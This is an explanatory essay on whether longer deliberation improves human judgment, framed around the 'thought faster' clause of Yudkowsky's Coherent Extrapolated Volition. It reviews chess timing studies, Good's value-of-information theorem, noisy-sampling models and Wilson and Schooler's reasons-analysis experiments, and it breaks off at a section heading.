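# Diminishing and Negative Returns to Longer Deliberation in Human Judgment

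## What "thinking longer" and "judging better" mean

Deliberation is conscious thinking about a question before answering it. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether longer deliberation improves people's judgments and choices, and about when it stops helping or does harm. Some find that more deliberation helps, but that each added minute helps less than the one before. Others report that people choose worse after analysing their reasons or when they have many options, and better after a period of distraction. Still others think that people spend most of their deliberation defending their first answer.

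One proposal about artificial intelligence depends heavily on who is right. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should serve what people would want under better conditions, which may differ from what they now say they want. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want with more knowledge, more thinking and other such improvements. For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky described it as what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster", were closer to being the people we would like to be, and had matured further in one another's company. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* still used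 this formula in April 2026.

The clause that concerns deliberation is "thought faster". Yudkowsky's example is a person who wants to get a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thinking, this person would see, and prefer, a simple way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. The example is about thinking longer, but thinking faster is equivalent in subjective time (time measured by the thinker's own mental steps), since a mind running at double speed fits two weeks of thought into one. Yudkowsky also extended the phrase to thinking smarter, with more neurons or more computing power, but experiments on ordinary people cannot test that part.

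Unlike Fred, who lacked a fact, the person with the ropes lacks only time, so the clause depends on the assumption that more thinking time alone improves a person's wishes. That assumption is easy to accept for the banana, because the goal stays fixed and three ropes are clearly less trouble than a contraption. It is much less obvious for a wish about whom to marry or how to share out money, where a week of thought may change the goal as well as the means. Yudkowsky proposed safeguards for extrapolations that go wrong, but the clause has little point unless extra thinking usually helps.

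### Four curves

The returns to deliberation are the change in the quality of a judgment per added unit of thinking time. If one plots quality against minutes of thought, the line could take any of four shapes:

- a steady gain, where the tenth minute improves the judgment as much as the first did
- a shrinking gain, where each minute helps less than the one before and quality levels off under a ceiling (diminishing returns)
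- a flat line, where the first answer is as good as any later one
- a rise and then a fall, where thinking helps up to some point and does damage after it (negative returns)

The shrinking gain has a standard formula. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first measurements of this kind to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two slightly unequal lines was longer and sorted their answers by the time they had taken. Researchers now commonly fit such results with an exponential approach to a limit:

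Q(t) = A × (1 − e^(−r(t − s)))

Here Q(t) is how much better than guessing the person does after thinking for time t. Until time s, the person does no better than guessing. Quality then rises toward a ceiling A at a rate set by r, closing the same fraction of the remaining gap in each equal stretch of time. If that fraction is half per minute, the first minute after s brings half of the total possible improvement, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. But the deadlines in one of Heitz's examples ranged from 200 to 700 milliseconds, and such an experiment can't show how a week of deliberation changes what a person wants.

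An experiment that compares only two thinking times can't show the full relationship between time and quality. If people do equally well after one minute and after five, thinking time may have no effect, quality may have reached its ceiling within the first minute, or it may have peaked at three minutes and then fallen.

These curves also leave out the cost of thinking. Net returns are the returns minus the cost of the time and effort. Suppose a perfect decision is worth €8 more than a guess, each minute of thought halves the remaining gap, and a minute of the thinker's time is worth €1. The first four minutes add €4, €2, €1 and €0.50. The third minute only covers its cost, and the fourth loses money even though the judgment is still improving. Heitz describes a procedure that the statistician Abraham Wald built on this idea in the 1940s, in which an inspector who must accept or reject a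 batch of goods examines items only until the risk of error is tolerable, because every further item costs something.

A person who complains of having overthought a decision may mean that the choice got worse, or only that it took too long. The difference matters for Yudkowsky's clause because an AI that works out what Fred would want after another week of thought does not use up a week of Fred's life. The only objection to the extra week would be that it made his judgment worse.

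### Time allowed, time taken and method

The time allowed for a decision, the time taken and the method used can each change while the other two stay the same. Suppose Marta is choosing between two winter coats in a shop that closes in an hour. The hour is the time allowed. She decides after ten minutes, which is the time taken. Her method, which her sister told her to use, is to list the good and bad points of each coat before she chooses. If the shop stayed open until midnight, she would probably still decide after ten minutes. If one coat were plainly better, she might need only one minute. She could also spend the same ten minutes trying both coats on again, without a list, and perhaps choose the other coat.

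Time taken is the easiest of these to record but the hardest to interpret, because people take longer over harder choices. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) compared 80,359 moves from tournament games between very strong professional chess players with the moves a chess engine rated best. Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a fall of about 2.3 percentage points in the chance of finding the engine's move.

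Grandmasters may do worse after long thinks because the positions are harder, since they play a good move at once if they see it and think longer when nothing stands out. Sunde and colleagues tried to allow for this with two measures of difficulty, the number of positions the engine had to search and the gap between the best move and the second best. After they adjusted for both, and for the time left on the clock, the fall shrank to 1.6 points per minute. That figure probably still reflects some difficulty, since a computer's search is a rough guide to what a human finds hard. The time left, which is the time allowed, had the opposite relationship with performance. Among comparable moves that took equally long, players with half an hour more on the clock found the best move nearly 2 points more often.

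Response times can mislead in the same way when no answer is correct. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) had 25 people choose repeatedly between a selfish and a generous split of money. The generous choices took longer, about 3.1 seconds against 2.8. But these people chose the selfish split 64% of the time, so more of the easy choices, which tend to be faster, were selfish. The difference in time disappeared once Krajbich and colleagues accounted for how strongly each person preferred one split to the other, so it isn't evidence that generosity needs reflection.

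Comparisons between people give different results again. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, participants who were slower on average were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.57. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, found only a weak link between response time and accuracy among 391 people who took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 pence, but the right answer is 5.

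To learn how time affects judgment, experimenters have to control how long people take, and people do not always comply. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, gave 3,667 people five puzzles of this sort under different rules. People with no special instructions typically took 93 seconds in total. Those who had to wait ten seconds before answering each puzzle typically took 100 seconds, so the rule hardly changed the time spent. A twenty-second wait raised the total to 139 seconds but still produced no more correct answers. Groups under time pressure did worse than people without limits, although only 30% of answers met the deadline when the limit was five seconds.

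Another group in the same experiment first worked through three practice questions, with explanations of the traps in them, and then saw an on-screen reminder to reconsider each answer. These people spent 127 seconds on the five puzzles, less than the group with the long wait, and got about 3.2 right, against 2.2 for people without training. The training itself took some minutes and taught them some things, so it changed more than their method, but the gain did not come from spending longer on the puzzles. *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* reports an earlier experiment with 1,748 people, run by a team that included Isler and Yilmaz, in which a delay again failed to help, while training and a request to justify each answer both did.

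Many of the best-known experiments on deliberation hold the time equal and vary the method. In a reasons analysis, the experimenter tells people to list the reasons for their preference before they state it. The unconscious thought advantage is the claim that people choose better after being distracted than after deliberating for the same time. Acker (2008), in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, tested it by having one group think about four cars for four minutes while another group did a word search. If the thinkers do badly in such a test, that is evidence against spending the four minutes that way, but they might still have done well by thinking for less time or at their own pace. Payne, Samper and colleagues (2008), in *Boundary Conditions on Unconscious Thought in Complex Decision Making*, found that people who deliberated for as long as they liked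 did better than people who had to deliberate for a long fixed interval.

### What counts as a better judgment

The criterion is the standard by which researchers call one judgment better than another. The clearest criterion is a correct answer, but researchers can use it only when somebody already knows that answer. It can also be too strict. Sunde and colleagues' main measure counts any move other than the chess engine's top-ranked one as a miss, even if it is almost as good, so they also measured how much worse each move was than the top-ranked one.

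When no answer is provably correct, researchers may judge people's answers by whether they agree with experts. This makes sense for a diagnosis but is more doubtful for the taste of a food, since experts may value qualities that the person eating it does not notice or want.

Acker described each invented car by twelve features, some good and some bad, and treated a judgment as better if it favoured the car with more good ones. The Hatsdun had nine and the Nabusi four. This rule gives cup holders the same weight as mileage. The Nabusi also has the leg room that the Hatsdun lacks, so a very tall buyer could have a good reason to prefer it and still be scored as judging worse. However, Acker asked his participants which features mattered most to them, and the cars with more good features also did better on those, which makes the count a more believable measure in his study.

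Other experiments measure how satisfied people are with their choices later. They let people choose something, such as a poster, and ask weeks later how happy they are with it. Acker left these experiments out when he pooled earlier results, because being satisfied with something over time is not the same as comparing several options on the spot. He was right to separate the two, since a buyer can pick the car with the most good features and be tired of it within months. Later satisfaction is also a limited measure of how well someone chose, because people get used to what they own and can't report how happy they would have been with an option they rejected.

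The remaining criterion is consistency, which means whether people give the same answer when asked again and whether their answers obey the rules of logic and probability. Researchers can check this without an outside standard, but people can be consistently wrong. The choice of criterion can determine the conclusion. Researchers who score people against logic have tended to reach more negative conclusions about human judgment than those who score them against events in the world.

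In the diamond example, the criteria agree that box B is the better choice. It holds the diamond, Fred would be happier with it, and he would not regret choosing it. Larger wishes can't be checked by opening a box. Fred could judge the result himself after thinking longer, but his approval would be weak evidence that the extra thinking helped, because that thinking also produced the approval.

### Effect sizes, pooled results and replications

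An effect size measures a difference in a way that allows comparison across experiments. The most common, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. Isler and Yilmaz's trained group got about 0.9 more puzzles right than people without training, and scores within each group typically spread about 1.6 puzzles around the average, so d was 0.58. At that size, a random person from the trained group would outscore a random person from the other group roughly two times in three, leaving ties aside. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large. Some report g, which is d slightly adjusted for small samples.

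Small samples are common in this field, and they are noisy. If the true effect is zero, an experiment with 20 people in each group will still produce a d of 0.3 or more in the hoped-for direction about one time in six. A meta-analysis reduces the noise by combining the effect sizes from many experiments into one average, normally giving more weight to the more precise ones. Acker's meta-analysis covered 17 experiments, some with as few as 13 people in a group. Careful people can disagree about which experiments measure the same thing and should be pooled.

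Pooling studies does not correct for results that were never published. Journals have tended to prefer striking findings, and researchers often don't submit null results. This publication bias makes the average published effect larger than the true effect. Acker also searched for unpublished work, but knew of two relevant data sets that he could not obtain.

A preregistered replication is a better protection. Researchers repeat an earlier experiment, but before collecting any data they record what they predict, how many people they will test and how they will analyse the answers. They cannot then pick out whichever comparison happened to come out well. Isler and Yilmaz preregistered a new experiment in the same way, and planned for about 200 people in each group so that they would be unlikely to miss even a small effect. However, a replication uses the same thinking times and criterion as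 the original. If the original experiment scored people's choice of car after four minutes of thought by counting the car's good features, repeating it will not show how well people choose after four days, or whether buyers like their cars.

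## The case that more thinking helps, by less each time

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that a perfectly rational person should never expect to lose by looking at free information before deciding. The proof is the most general argument for thinking longer about a question, and its assumptions help explain how thinking longer could do harm.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bet on a horse called Red Rum. The bet earns $1 if Red Rum wins and loses $1 if he doesn't, and a tipster offers a free forecast. Suppose a bettor gives the horse a 50% chance, so the bet is worth nothing on average. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the tipster will forecast a win, which would raise her estimate of the horse's chance to 80%. A forecast of a loss would lower it to 30%. She would bet only after a forecast of a win, when the bet is worth 60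 cents on average, so listening first is worth 40% of 60 cents, or 24 cents. She may still lose, since she expects one in five forecasts of a win to be wrong, but she cannot expect to be worse off for listening.

In general, a person can choose an act now, or can first find out which of several possible results is true and then choose. Write p(k) for the probability of result k, and U(a, k) for the expected utility of act a given result k, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Good's inequality is:

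Σₖ p(k) × maxₐ U(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ p(k) × U(a, k)

The left side is the value of finding out first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. To prove the inequality, let a* be the act the person would choose now. After any result k, they can still choose a*, so the best act given k is worth at least U(a*, k). The same is true when we average over all k, and the average of U(a*, k) is the right side. Schwarz summarizes this in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* by saying that the maximum of an average can't exceed the average of the maxima. The two sides are equal only if a* would still be a best choice after every possible result. For example, the tip is worth nothing to the bettor if she would back Red Rum whatever the tipster told her.

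*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates the theorem as the claim that a Bayesian agent (one that updates beliefs by the rules of probability) trusts a better-informed version of itself. Fred, who has guessed the wrong box, therefore has a reason to defer to a version of himself who has looked inside both boxes.

### What thinking is worth without new facts

Good's theorem supports the part of Yudkowsky's formula about knowing more, but it does not directly support the part about thinking longer, because a person who only thinks observes nothing new. The ideal agent in Good's proof already sees every consequence of what it knows. Given the rules of chess and a position, it would know the best move at once and gain nothing from thinking, whereas a grandmaster with the same facts may need half an hour to choose a move.

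*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) shows that the obvious way to calculate the value of information can fail for agents with limited computing power, and corrects it by treating computation as part of the decision. Under the corrected method, learning the first 20 digits of a lock's combination has positive value, and so does buying a more powerful computer, even though the computer supplies no new facts.

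The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea more fully in 1991. They treated each piece of thinking as an act with its own benefits and costs. The value of a computation is then the improvement it is likely to bring to the decision, minus the cost of the time it takes. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, apply this to chess and define the benefit as:

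ΔU = U(m₁) − U(m₀)

Here m₀ is the move the player would make without further thought, m₁ is the move they would make after further thought, and U is the true value of a move, measured as the chance of winning. If further thought only confirms the first move, ΔU is zero, no matter how much the player has learned about the position.

A player cannot know ΔU before thinking, so they have to estimate it. Suppose move A seems to give a 55% chance of winning and move B a 50% chance. The player expects a closer look to put B at either 70% or 30%, with equal probability. At 70% they would switch to B and gain 15 points, and at 30% they would stay with A and gain nothing. The closer look therefore adds 7.5 points on average, and the player should take it if using the time lowers their chance of winning by less than that. If it could only move B to 52% or 48%, it would gain them nothing, because they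 would choose A either way.

The bettor's calculation applies here too, with the result of a train of thought in place of the tipster's forecast. A thinker who handles the results of their own thinking as well as Good's agent handles evidence should never expect to lose by thinking longer, as long as the extra time has no downside.

### Conditions that people break

Time spent thinking could usually be used for something else, but that affects only the net returns. Other conditions of the theorem matter even if the thinker has unlimited time.

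An ideal agent draws the right conclusions from what they find. Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos showing that free information can make people worse off if they forget things, take signals at face value, believe what they wish were true or refuse to change their minds. People thinking on their own are especially prone to these faults because they alone choose which considerations to look at. If Marta recalls only the good points of the coat she already prefers, another ten minutes of thought will make her more confident without making her more likely to be right.

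Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample is stranger, because the person in it has none of these faults. A clock has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, numbered from 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can only narrow the hand down to three neighbouring positions. If the hand is at 53, they can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so they think the number is probably even, when it is odd. A glance misleads them in the same way at all 60 positions. Suppose a bet on "odd" or "even" costs 60 cents and returns $1 if it wins. Before looking, they would sensibly refuse both bets, but after looking they would always buy the losing one.

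Someone who knew exactly which three positions the glance had left open could avoid the losing bet, because only a hand at 53 leaves those three open. Ahmed and Salow reply that the person can't tell exactly which three they are. The bet also loses only if the three seem about equally likely, since someone who strongly favoured the middle one would bet correctly. The example is contrived, but vague impressions are common in ordinary deliberation, and the case gives some reason to doubt that an extra impression is always harmless.

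The theorem also fails if finding something out changes what the options are worth. Schwarz gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first read a summary of the novel's plot. The summary is free and accurate, but it spoils the novel, so the reader is better off choosing without it.

A last condition is dynamic consistency, which *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists among the theorem's requirements. It means roughly that the later self carries out the choices the earlier self would have wanted, given what they have learned. Someone whose week of reflection changes what they want from a marriage may violate this condition, and their earlier and later selves may disagree about whether the week helped. The paper argues that refining one's values can also have large expected benefits, even for players in games of extreme conflict. But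 that needs an argument beyond Good's, which holds the person's values fixed.

If these conditions fail, more thinking can do harm, but how often it does depends on how people actually think.

### Why the gains shrink

Good's inequality does not give the size of the gain from each further piece of evidence. A simple model of noisy evidence does. Suppose Ana is choosing between two jobs and would in fact be happier in the first. Each time she imagines a day in both, she gets a rough impression of how much better one is than the other. On average these impressions match the true difference, δ, but single impressions vary around it with a standard deviation of σ. She collects n impressions and takes the job that comes out ahead on average. If the impressions are independent, their average has a standard deviation of only σ/√n, so her chance of choosing the better job is:

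P(right) = Φ(δ√n / σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below a point x standard deviations above its middle, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. If δ/σ is 0.2, the noise in a single impression is five times as large as the difference she is trying to detect.

| Impressions | Chance of choosing the better job | Average gain from each added impression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 58% | 7.9 points |
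| 4 | 66% | 2.5 points |
| 16 | 79% | 1.1 points |
| 64 | 95% | 0.3 points |

Ana's chance of being right never falls, but it rises more and more slowly. The first impression helps her about as much as the next three together. She has to collect four times as many impressions to halve the noise in her average.

The returns also depend on how hard the choice is. If the difference between the jobs were as large as the noise, one impression would make her 84% likely to be right, and four would make her 98% likely. A fifth would add almost nothing. If her impressions are all biased in the same direction, perhaps because the worse job had the more charming interviewer, averaging more of them will not correct that bias.

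### Chess players with more time

Chess is a good test of this model because engines can score every move and clocks record how long each one took. Several studies have found that both experts and novices play better moves when they have more time. Russek and colleagues cite, among others, Chabris and Hearst (2003) on grandmasters' errors at different playing speeds, Burns (2004) on speed in skilled play, and Moxley and colleagues (2012) on experts' tactical decisions.

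Online chess has since made much larger comparisons possible. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Howard (2023) compared about 9.1 million moves from three-minute and five-minute games on the website Lichess, matching moves by the same players at the same stage of the game. He scored each move by how much it changed a chess engine's evaluation of the position, measured in pawns. Players spent about 1.7 seconds longer on each move in the five-minute games, and each of those extra seconds improved the move by about 0.03 pawns.

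This comparison is close to an experiment on time allowed, but players choose which kind of game to play, and they may face somewhat different positions in longer games. In a related analysis of games with neighbouring time limits, Howard checked for such differences by comparing how many pieces were left on the board and how often the opponent had just captured a piece or given check. He found only small differences, and adjusting for them did not change his conclusions.

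Howard also found sharply diminishing returns. Across games lasting from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, one more second added nearly 100 times less to the chance of winning when the time limit was ten times longer. That ratio is rough because different people played under different limits, but the direction fits the model.

Russek and colleagues asked whether chess players think longest where thinking helps most. They had the engine Stockfish search each position from 12.49 million Lichess games to a depth of one move and to a depth of 15. They used the engine's choice after the shallow search as m₀, the move a player would make without much thought, and its choice after the deep search as m₁. In one position, the shallow search recommends taking a pawn with the queen, but the deep search shows that this lets the opponent force checkmate, so thinking is very valuable there.

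Players thought longer in such positions. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when the deep search improved the chance of winning by 40 points than when it made no difference. In one-minute games, the difference was about two-thirds of a second. The pattern appeared under all 11 time limits and was somewhat stronger among better players. People also slowed down when the deep search led to the same move as the shallow one but rated the moves very differently. The extra thinking turned out to be unnecessary in those positions, but the players could not have known that beforehand.

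The result shows that players have some sense of when their first idea is likely to be wrong, so they do most of their long thinking in the positions where mistakes are most likely. It does not show that the extra seconds produced better moves, and an engine searching 15 moves deep is a crude stand-in for a person thinking.

### Why the slower moves are worse

The grandmasters whom Sunde and colleagues studied found the engine's move less often when they took longer, even after adjustment for the difficulty of the position. This looks like direct evidence of negative returns. But slow moves can be worse than quick ones even if every player improves by thinking longer. Imagine a player who meets 100 easy positions and 100 hard ones:

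| | Quick moves | Slow moves |
|---|---|---|
| Easy positions | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard positions | 8 of 20 right (40%) | 44 of 80 right (55%) |
| All positions | 80 of 100 right (80%) | 63 of 100 right (63%) |

In these invented figures, slow moves are better than quick ones in both easy and hard positions, yet 17 points worse overall. This is because the player makes most slow moves in hard positions and most quick ones in easy positions.

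Howard's data show this reversal. When he compared slower moves with faster ones, each additional second went with a move about 0.04 pawns worse in three-minute games and 0.02 pawns worse in five-minute games. When he used only the differences in time that came from the time limit, each additional second made the move 0.03 pawns better. The time limit is the same for every position in a game, so it does not give players more time for hard positions.

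Sunde and colleagues use a 2018 model by the economists Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki to explain why slow moves were worse even after adjusting for difficulty. The person in the model gathers noisy evidence about two options, as Ana does, but can stop at any time, and each moment spent reduces their payoff. They also do not know in advance how much the options differ in value.

If the evidence soon points clearly to one option, the options probably differ a lot in value, and the person stops early and is usually right. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, the options are probably close in value. More evidence is then less useful, because telling the options apart would take a long time and choosing the worse one would do little harm. The person therefore settles for weaker evidence, so late decisions are wrong more often than early ones, though they would have been wrong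 even more often if made sooner.

Under this model, the adjustment was not enough because an engine can't measure how hard a position is for a particular player at a particular moment. A grandmaster who has studied a similar position may see the right move in seconds, while another spends twenty minutes looking for it. Sunde and colleagues also found that longer thinking went with especially poor results in complicated positions, and suggested that players rely more on intuition and experience in those positions. But that pattern reversed when they measured how much worse each move was than the best one, instead of whether it was the best, so it is weak evidence that thinking fails in hard positions.

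A better check is to compare attempts at the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, did this with 4,091 human attempts at 400 puzzles from H-ARC, a collection of visual puzzles that people solve by editing a grid. Across all the attempts, successes and failures took nearly the same time. Among attempts at the same puzzle, however, successful ones took about 27% longer. The overall comparison hid this difference because people solved the easier puzzles both faster and more often. The gap was about 38% on the hardest quarter of the puzzles and about 14% on the easiest quarter. Successful attempts at the same problem also took longer in a set of about 20,000 attempts at relational reasoning problems.

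Wang's comparison removes differences between puzzles but not between people. The data don't identify participants, so Wang could not compare a person's long attempts with their short ones. People who care more about the task may both persist for longer and reason better. Some of the extra time also went on editing the grid, and the difference fell by about half once Wang adjusted for the number of edits. In some failed attempts, people probably gave up. The fastest quarter of failed attempts typically involved only 16 edits, against 79 for the slowest quarter. The results therefore don't show that forcing everyone to work 27% longer would produce more solutions.

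When researchers hold the problem fixed, or vary the time for reasons unrelated to the problem, the association between slowness and error disappears or reverses. This makes it hard to take the grandmasters' slow moves as evidence that longer thought does harm. The evidence covers seconds and minutes of thought about questions with right answers. A grandmaster who has already spent forty minutes on a move might do better to trust an earlier idea, but the chess studies do not show this.

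### When to stop

Net returns can turn negative while a judgment is still improving, and in Ana's case we can calculate when. Suppose each impression takes time she values at 10 cents, choosing correctly is worth €10 more than choosing wrongly, and δ/σ is still 0.2. An impression is then worth collecting only if it raises her chance of being right by at least one percentage point. The tenth raises it by slightly more than that and the eleventh by slightly less, so she should stop after ten, when she is only 74% likely to be right. If choosing correctly were worth €100 more, she should collect 76 impressions, which would make her 96% likely to be right.

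Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda (2025), in *Pause before action*, tested the effect of short waits on a very simple task. They showed people grids of 2,500 black and white tiles and asked whether more than half of the tiles were black. One group could answer immediately. For two other groups, the answer buttons appeared only after 1 second or 2.5 seconds, while the grid stayed visible. Each group had about 40 people, and each person judged 360 grids.

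| | No wait | 1 second | 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on hard grids (45% or 55% black) | 67% | 75% | 78% |
| Correct on easy grids (35% or 65% black) | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| Irritation with the wait, from 0 to 100 | not asked | 29 | 42 |

The first second raised accuracy on both kinds of grid by about 8 points. The next second and a half added only 2 points on the hard grids, which could easily be chance, and almost nothing on the easy ones, but it made people more irritated. Shirasuna and colleagues conclude that a short wait gives the best balance, which is reasonable for this task, although they had no common scale for weighing irritation against errors. In their simulation, the total benefit peaked early and then fell, but they had assumed that the penalty for thinking rises steadily while accuracy levels off, which almost guarantees such a peak.

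The experiment again shows that the time people take can be a misleading guide to whether longer thinking helps. The groups who had to wait were more accurate, but within the groups, slower answers were generally less accurate, even among grids with the same proportion of black tiles. That pattern may be another effect of selection, since grids with the same proportion can still differ in how hard they are to judge.

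Waiting helped more here than in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, where a forced delay did not help people solve puzzles with tempting wrong answers. This is probably because people get more evidence about the tiles when they look at a grid for an extra second. Someone who is sure that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 10 pence may wait out the delay without reconsidering.

People who set their own pace do not always stop thinking at the right point. Howard compared how much another second of thought improved a chess player's chance of winning with how much it reduced that chance by leaving less time for later moves. In games with limits of 30 seconds, one minute and five minutes, the gain was about half the loss. He roughly estimated that the players were thinking about 40% too long. Given how many comparisons he made, the result for five-minute games could be due to chance, but the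 results for the two shorter limits are very unlikely to be. The weakest players misjudged most. In the fastest games, they lost three to six times as much as they gained from another second of thought, while Howard found no clear imbalance for the best players.

When a player in a one-minute game on the chess site Lichess has ten seconds left, the site beeps and turns the clock red. After the beep, players moved faster and their mistakes grew by about 0.37 pawns on average. Howard argues that the beep still improved their chances of winning, because they had been using too much time to find slightly better moves. He could not rule out that some of them then hurried too much.

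Oud and colleagues (2016) reported a related error, in which people spend too long on choices that matter little. The sampling model suggests why this error is easy to make. Suppose the noise in each of Ana's impressions is €10. If one job is €2 better than the other, her first impression raises her chance of getting that €2 by 7.9 percentage points, which is worth 16 cents. If the difference is only 20 cents, her first impression raises her chance by 0.8 points, which is worth about a sixth of a cent. When the options are ten times closer, thinking is worth a hundred times less. But close options also feel hardest to choose between, so a person who keeps going until they feel sure will spend the most time on them.

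## The case that analysing one's reasons worsens judgment

In the chess games and the tile experiment, extra thinking time at worst brought no benefit, but *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reported harm. Students who were asked to think about why they liked or disliked some jams and college courses then agreed less with expert opinion than students who had not thought about their reasons.

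### Jams, courses and posters

In the first experiment, 49 students tasted five brands of strawberry jam and rated how much they liked each one. Wilson and Schooler had picked brands whose ratings from trained experts ranged from good to bad. Before rating the jams, half of the students did a reasons analysis, writing down why they liked or disliked each one. The other half, the control group, wrote down why they had chosen their university major.

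The control group's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with only 0.11 for the students who had analysed their reasons (*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, The MIT Press Reader, an extract from Newell and Shanks's *Open Minded*, 2023). The control group could roughly tell the better jams from the worse ones, but the other group hardly could. For example, if the experts rank five jams in the order A, B, C, D, E, a student who ranks them B, C, A, E, D has a correlation of 0.6 with the experts, and one who ranks them C, B, E, A, D has a correlation of 0.1.

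In the second experiment, 243 students considered which courses to take the following semester. One group analysed the reasons for their feelings about the courses, a second group evaluated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Students' evaluations of the courses served as the expert opinion. The first two groups made choices that agreed less with these evaluations than the control group's did.

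Two years later, Wilson and Schooler joined four other psychologists to test whether people come to regret choices made after analysing their reasons. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh. The other three were humorous, including a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters and then learned, unexpectedly, that they could take one home. They chose in private from bins of rolled-up posters, so the experimenter could not see which one they took.

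| | Control group | Reasons group |
|---|---|---|
| Average liking for the art posters, from 1 to 9 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average liking for the humorous posters, from 1 to 9 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Chose an art poster | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Satisfaction some weeks later, in standard scores | +0.26 | −0.26 |

An experimenter phoned the women an average of about 25 days later and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they would keep it, how much they liked it and what price they would sell it for. The women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied than the control group, with a d of about 0.7. Yet just before choosing, they had given the poster they later took a higher average rating than the control group had, 8.4 out of 9 against 7.9.

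### How listing reasons could change a preference

Wilson and colleagues explain the result as a sequence of steps. Someone looks at a Monet and likes it, without knowing exactly why. When she has to give reasons, she picks ones that come to mind easily and sound plausible. She may notice that some of the colours are not very pleasing and that a haystack is a boring subject. The mood of the painting may have mattered more to her, but it is harder to put into words. She then adopts the opinion that her reasons support and chooses a different picture. After a few weeks she has forgotten the reasons, sees pictures in her usual way again and regrets the choice.

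The harm comes from a change in how much weight each feature gets. Suppose Ben is choosing between a Monet and a cat poster, and he scores three features of each out of ten:

| | Monet | Cat | Usual weight | Weight after listing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 9 | 3 | 60% | 20% |
| Colours | 5 | 6 | 20% | 40% |
| Subject | 3 | 8 | 20% | 40% |
| Total with usual weights | 7.0 | 4.6 | | |
| Total after listing reasons | 5.0 | 6.2 | | |

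Ben takes the cat only because he gives more weight to the features he can easily describe. His opinion of each feature stays the same. Once his usual weights return, he would score the cat at 4.6 and the poster he rejected at 7.0. He would choose the cat whenever he gave mood less than a third of the total weight and split the rest equally between colours and subject.

The example assumes that Ben's usual weights are the right ones. Wilson and colleagues openly make the same assumption. They think people are often good at weighing things up in a way that suits them, even when they can't explain how.

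The students' written reasons fit this account. On average they gave about twice as many reasons for liking a humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92), although the control group greatly preferred the art. An assistant judged from these reasons how much each student seemed to like each poster, and the judgments had an average correlation of 0.93 with the student's later ratings. *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!* (2022), which examined how people judge image quality, suggests that explaining a choice similarly shifts attention towards less important features, while people who decide silently put more emphasis on the most important one.

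People can also give reasons for a choice they never made. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, sampled their favourite again and explained why they preferred it. The experimenters had secretly switched the samples, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. This supports the idea that people's stated reasons can be a poor guide to why they chose something. It also suggests that many shoppers had only a weak preference between jams, which a few minutes of writing could easily upset. A strong preference might be much harder to change.

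Wilson and Schooler proposed a different mechanism for the students who evaluated every attribute of every course. Most courses have some good features and some bad ones, so a person who considers them all tends to rate every course as moderate. Suppose a student cares most about the teaching and the subject. She gives course A 9 and 8 on these, and course B 3 and 4, so A's average is five points higher. She then rates eight more features, such as the timetable and the length of the reading list, and both courses average 5 on those. Over all ten features, A averages 5.7 and B averages 4.7, so A's lead shrinks to one point.

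She still prefers A, but if her mood and memory add noise to the comparison with a standard deviation of two points, flattening lowers her chance of choosing A from 99% to 69%. Flattening makes choices more haphazard, whereas the other mechanism pushes people who think of the same handy reasons in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues found no sign of flattening in the poster experiment, where the gap between each woman's highest and lowest ratings was about the same in both groups.

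### Describing a face

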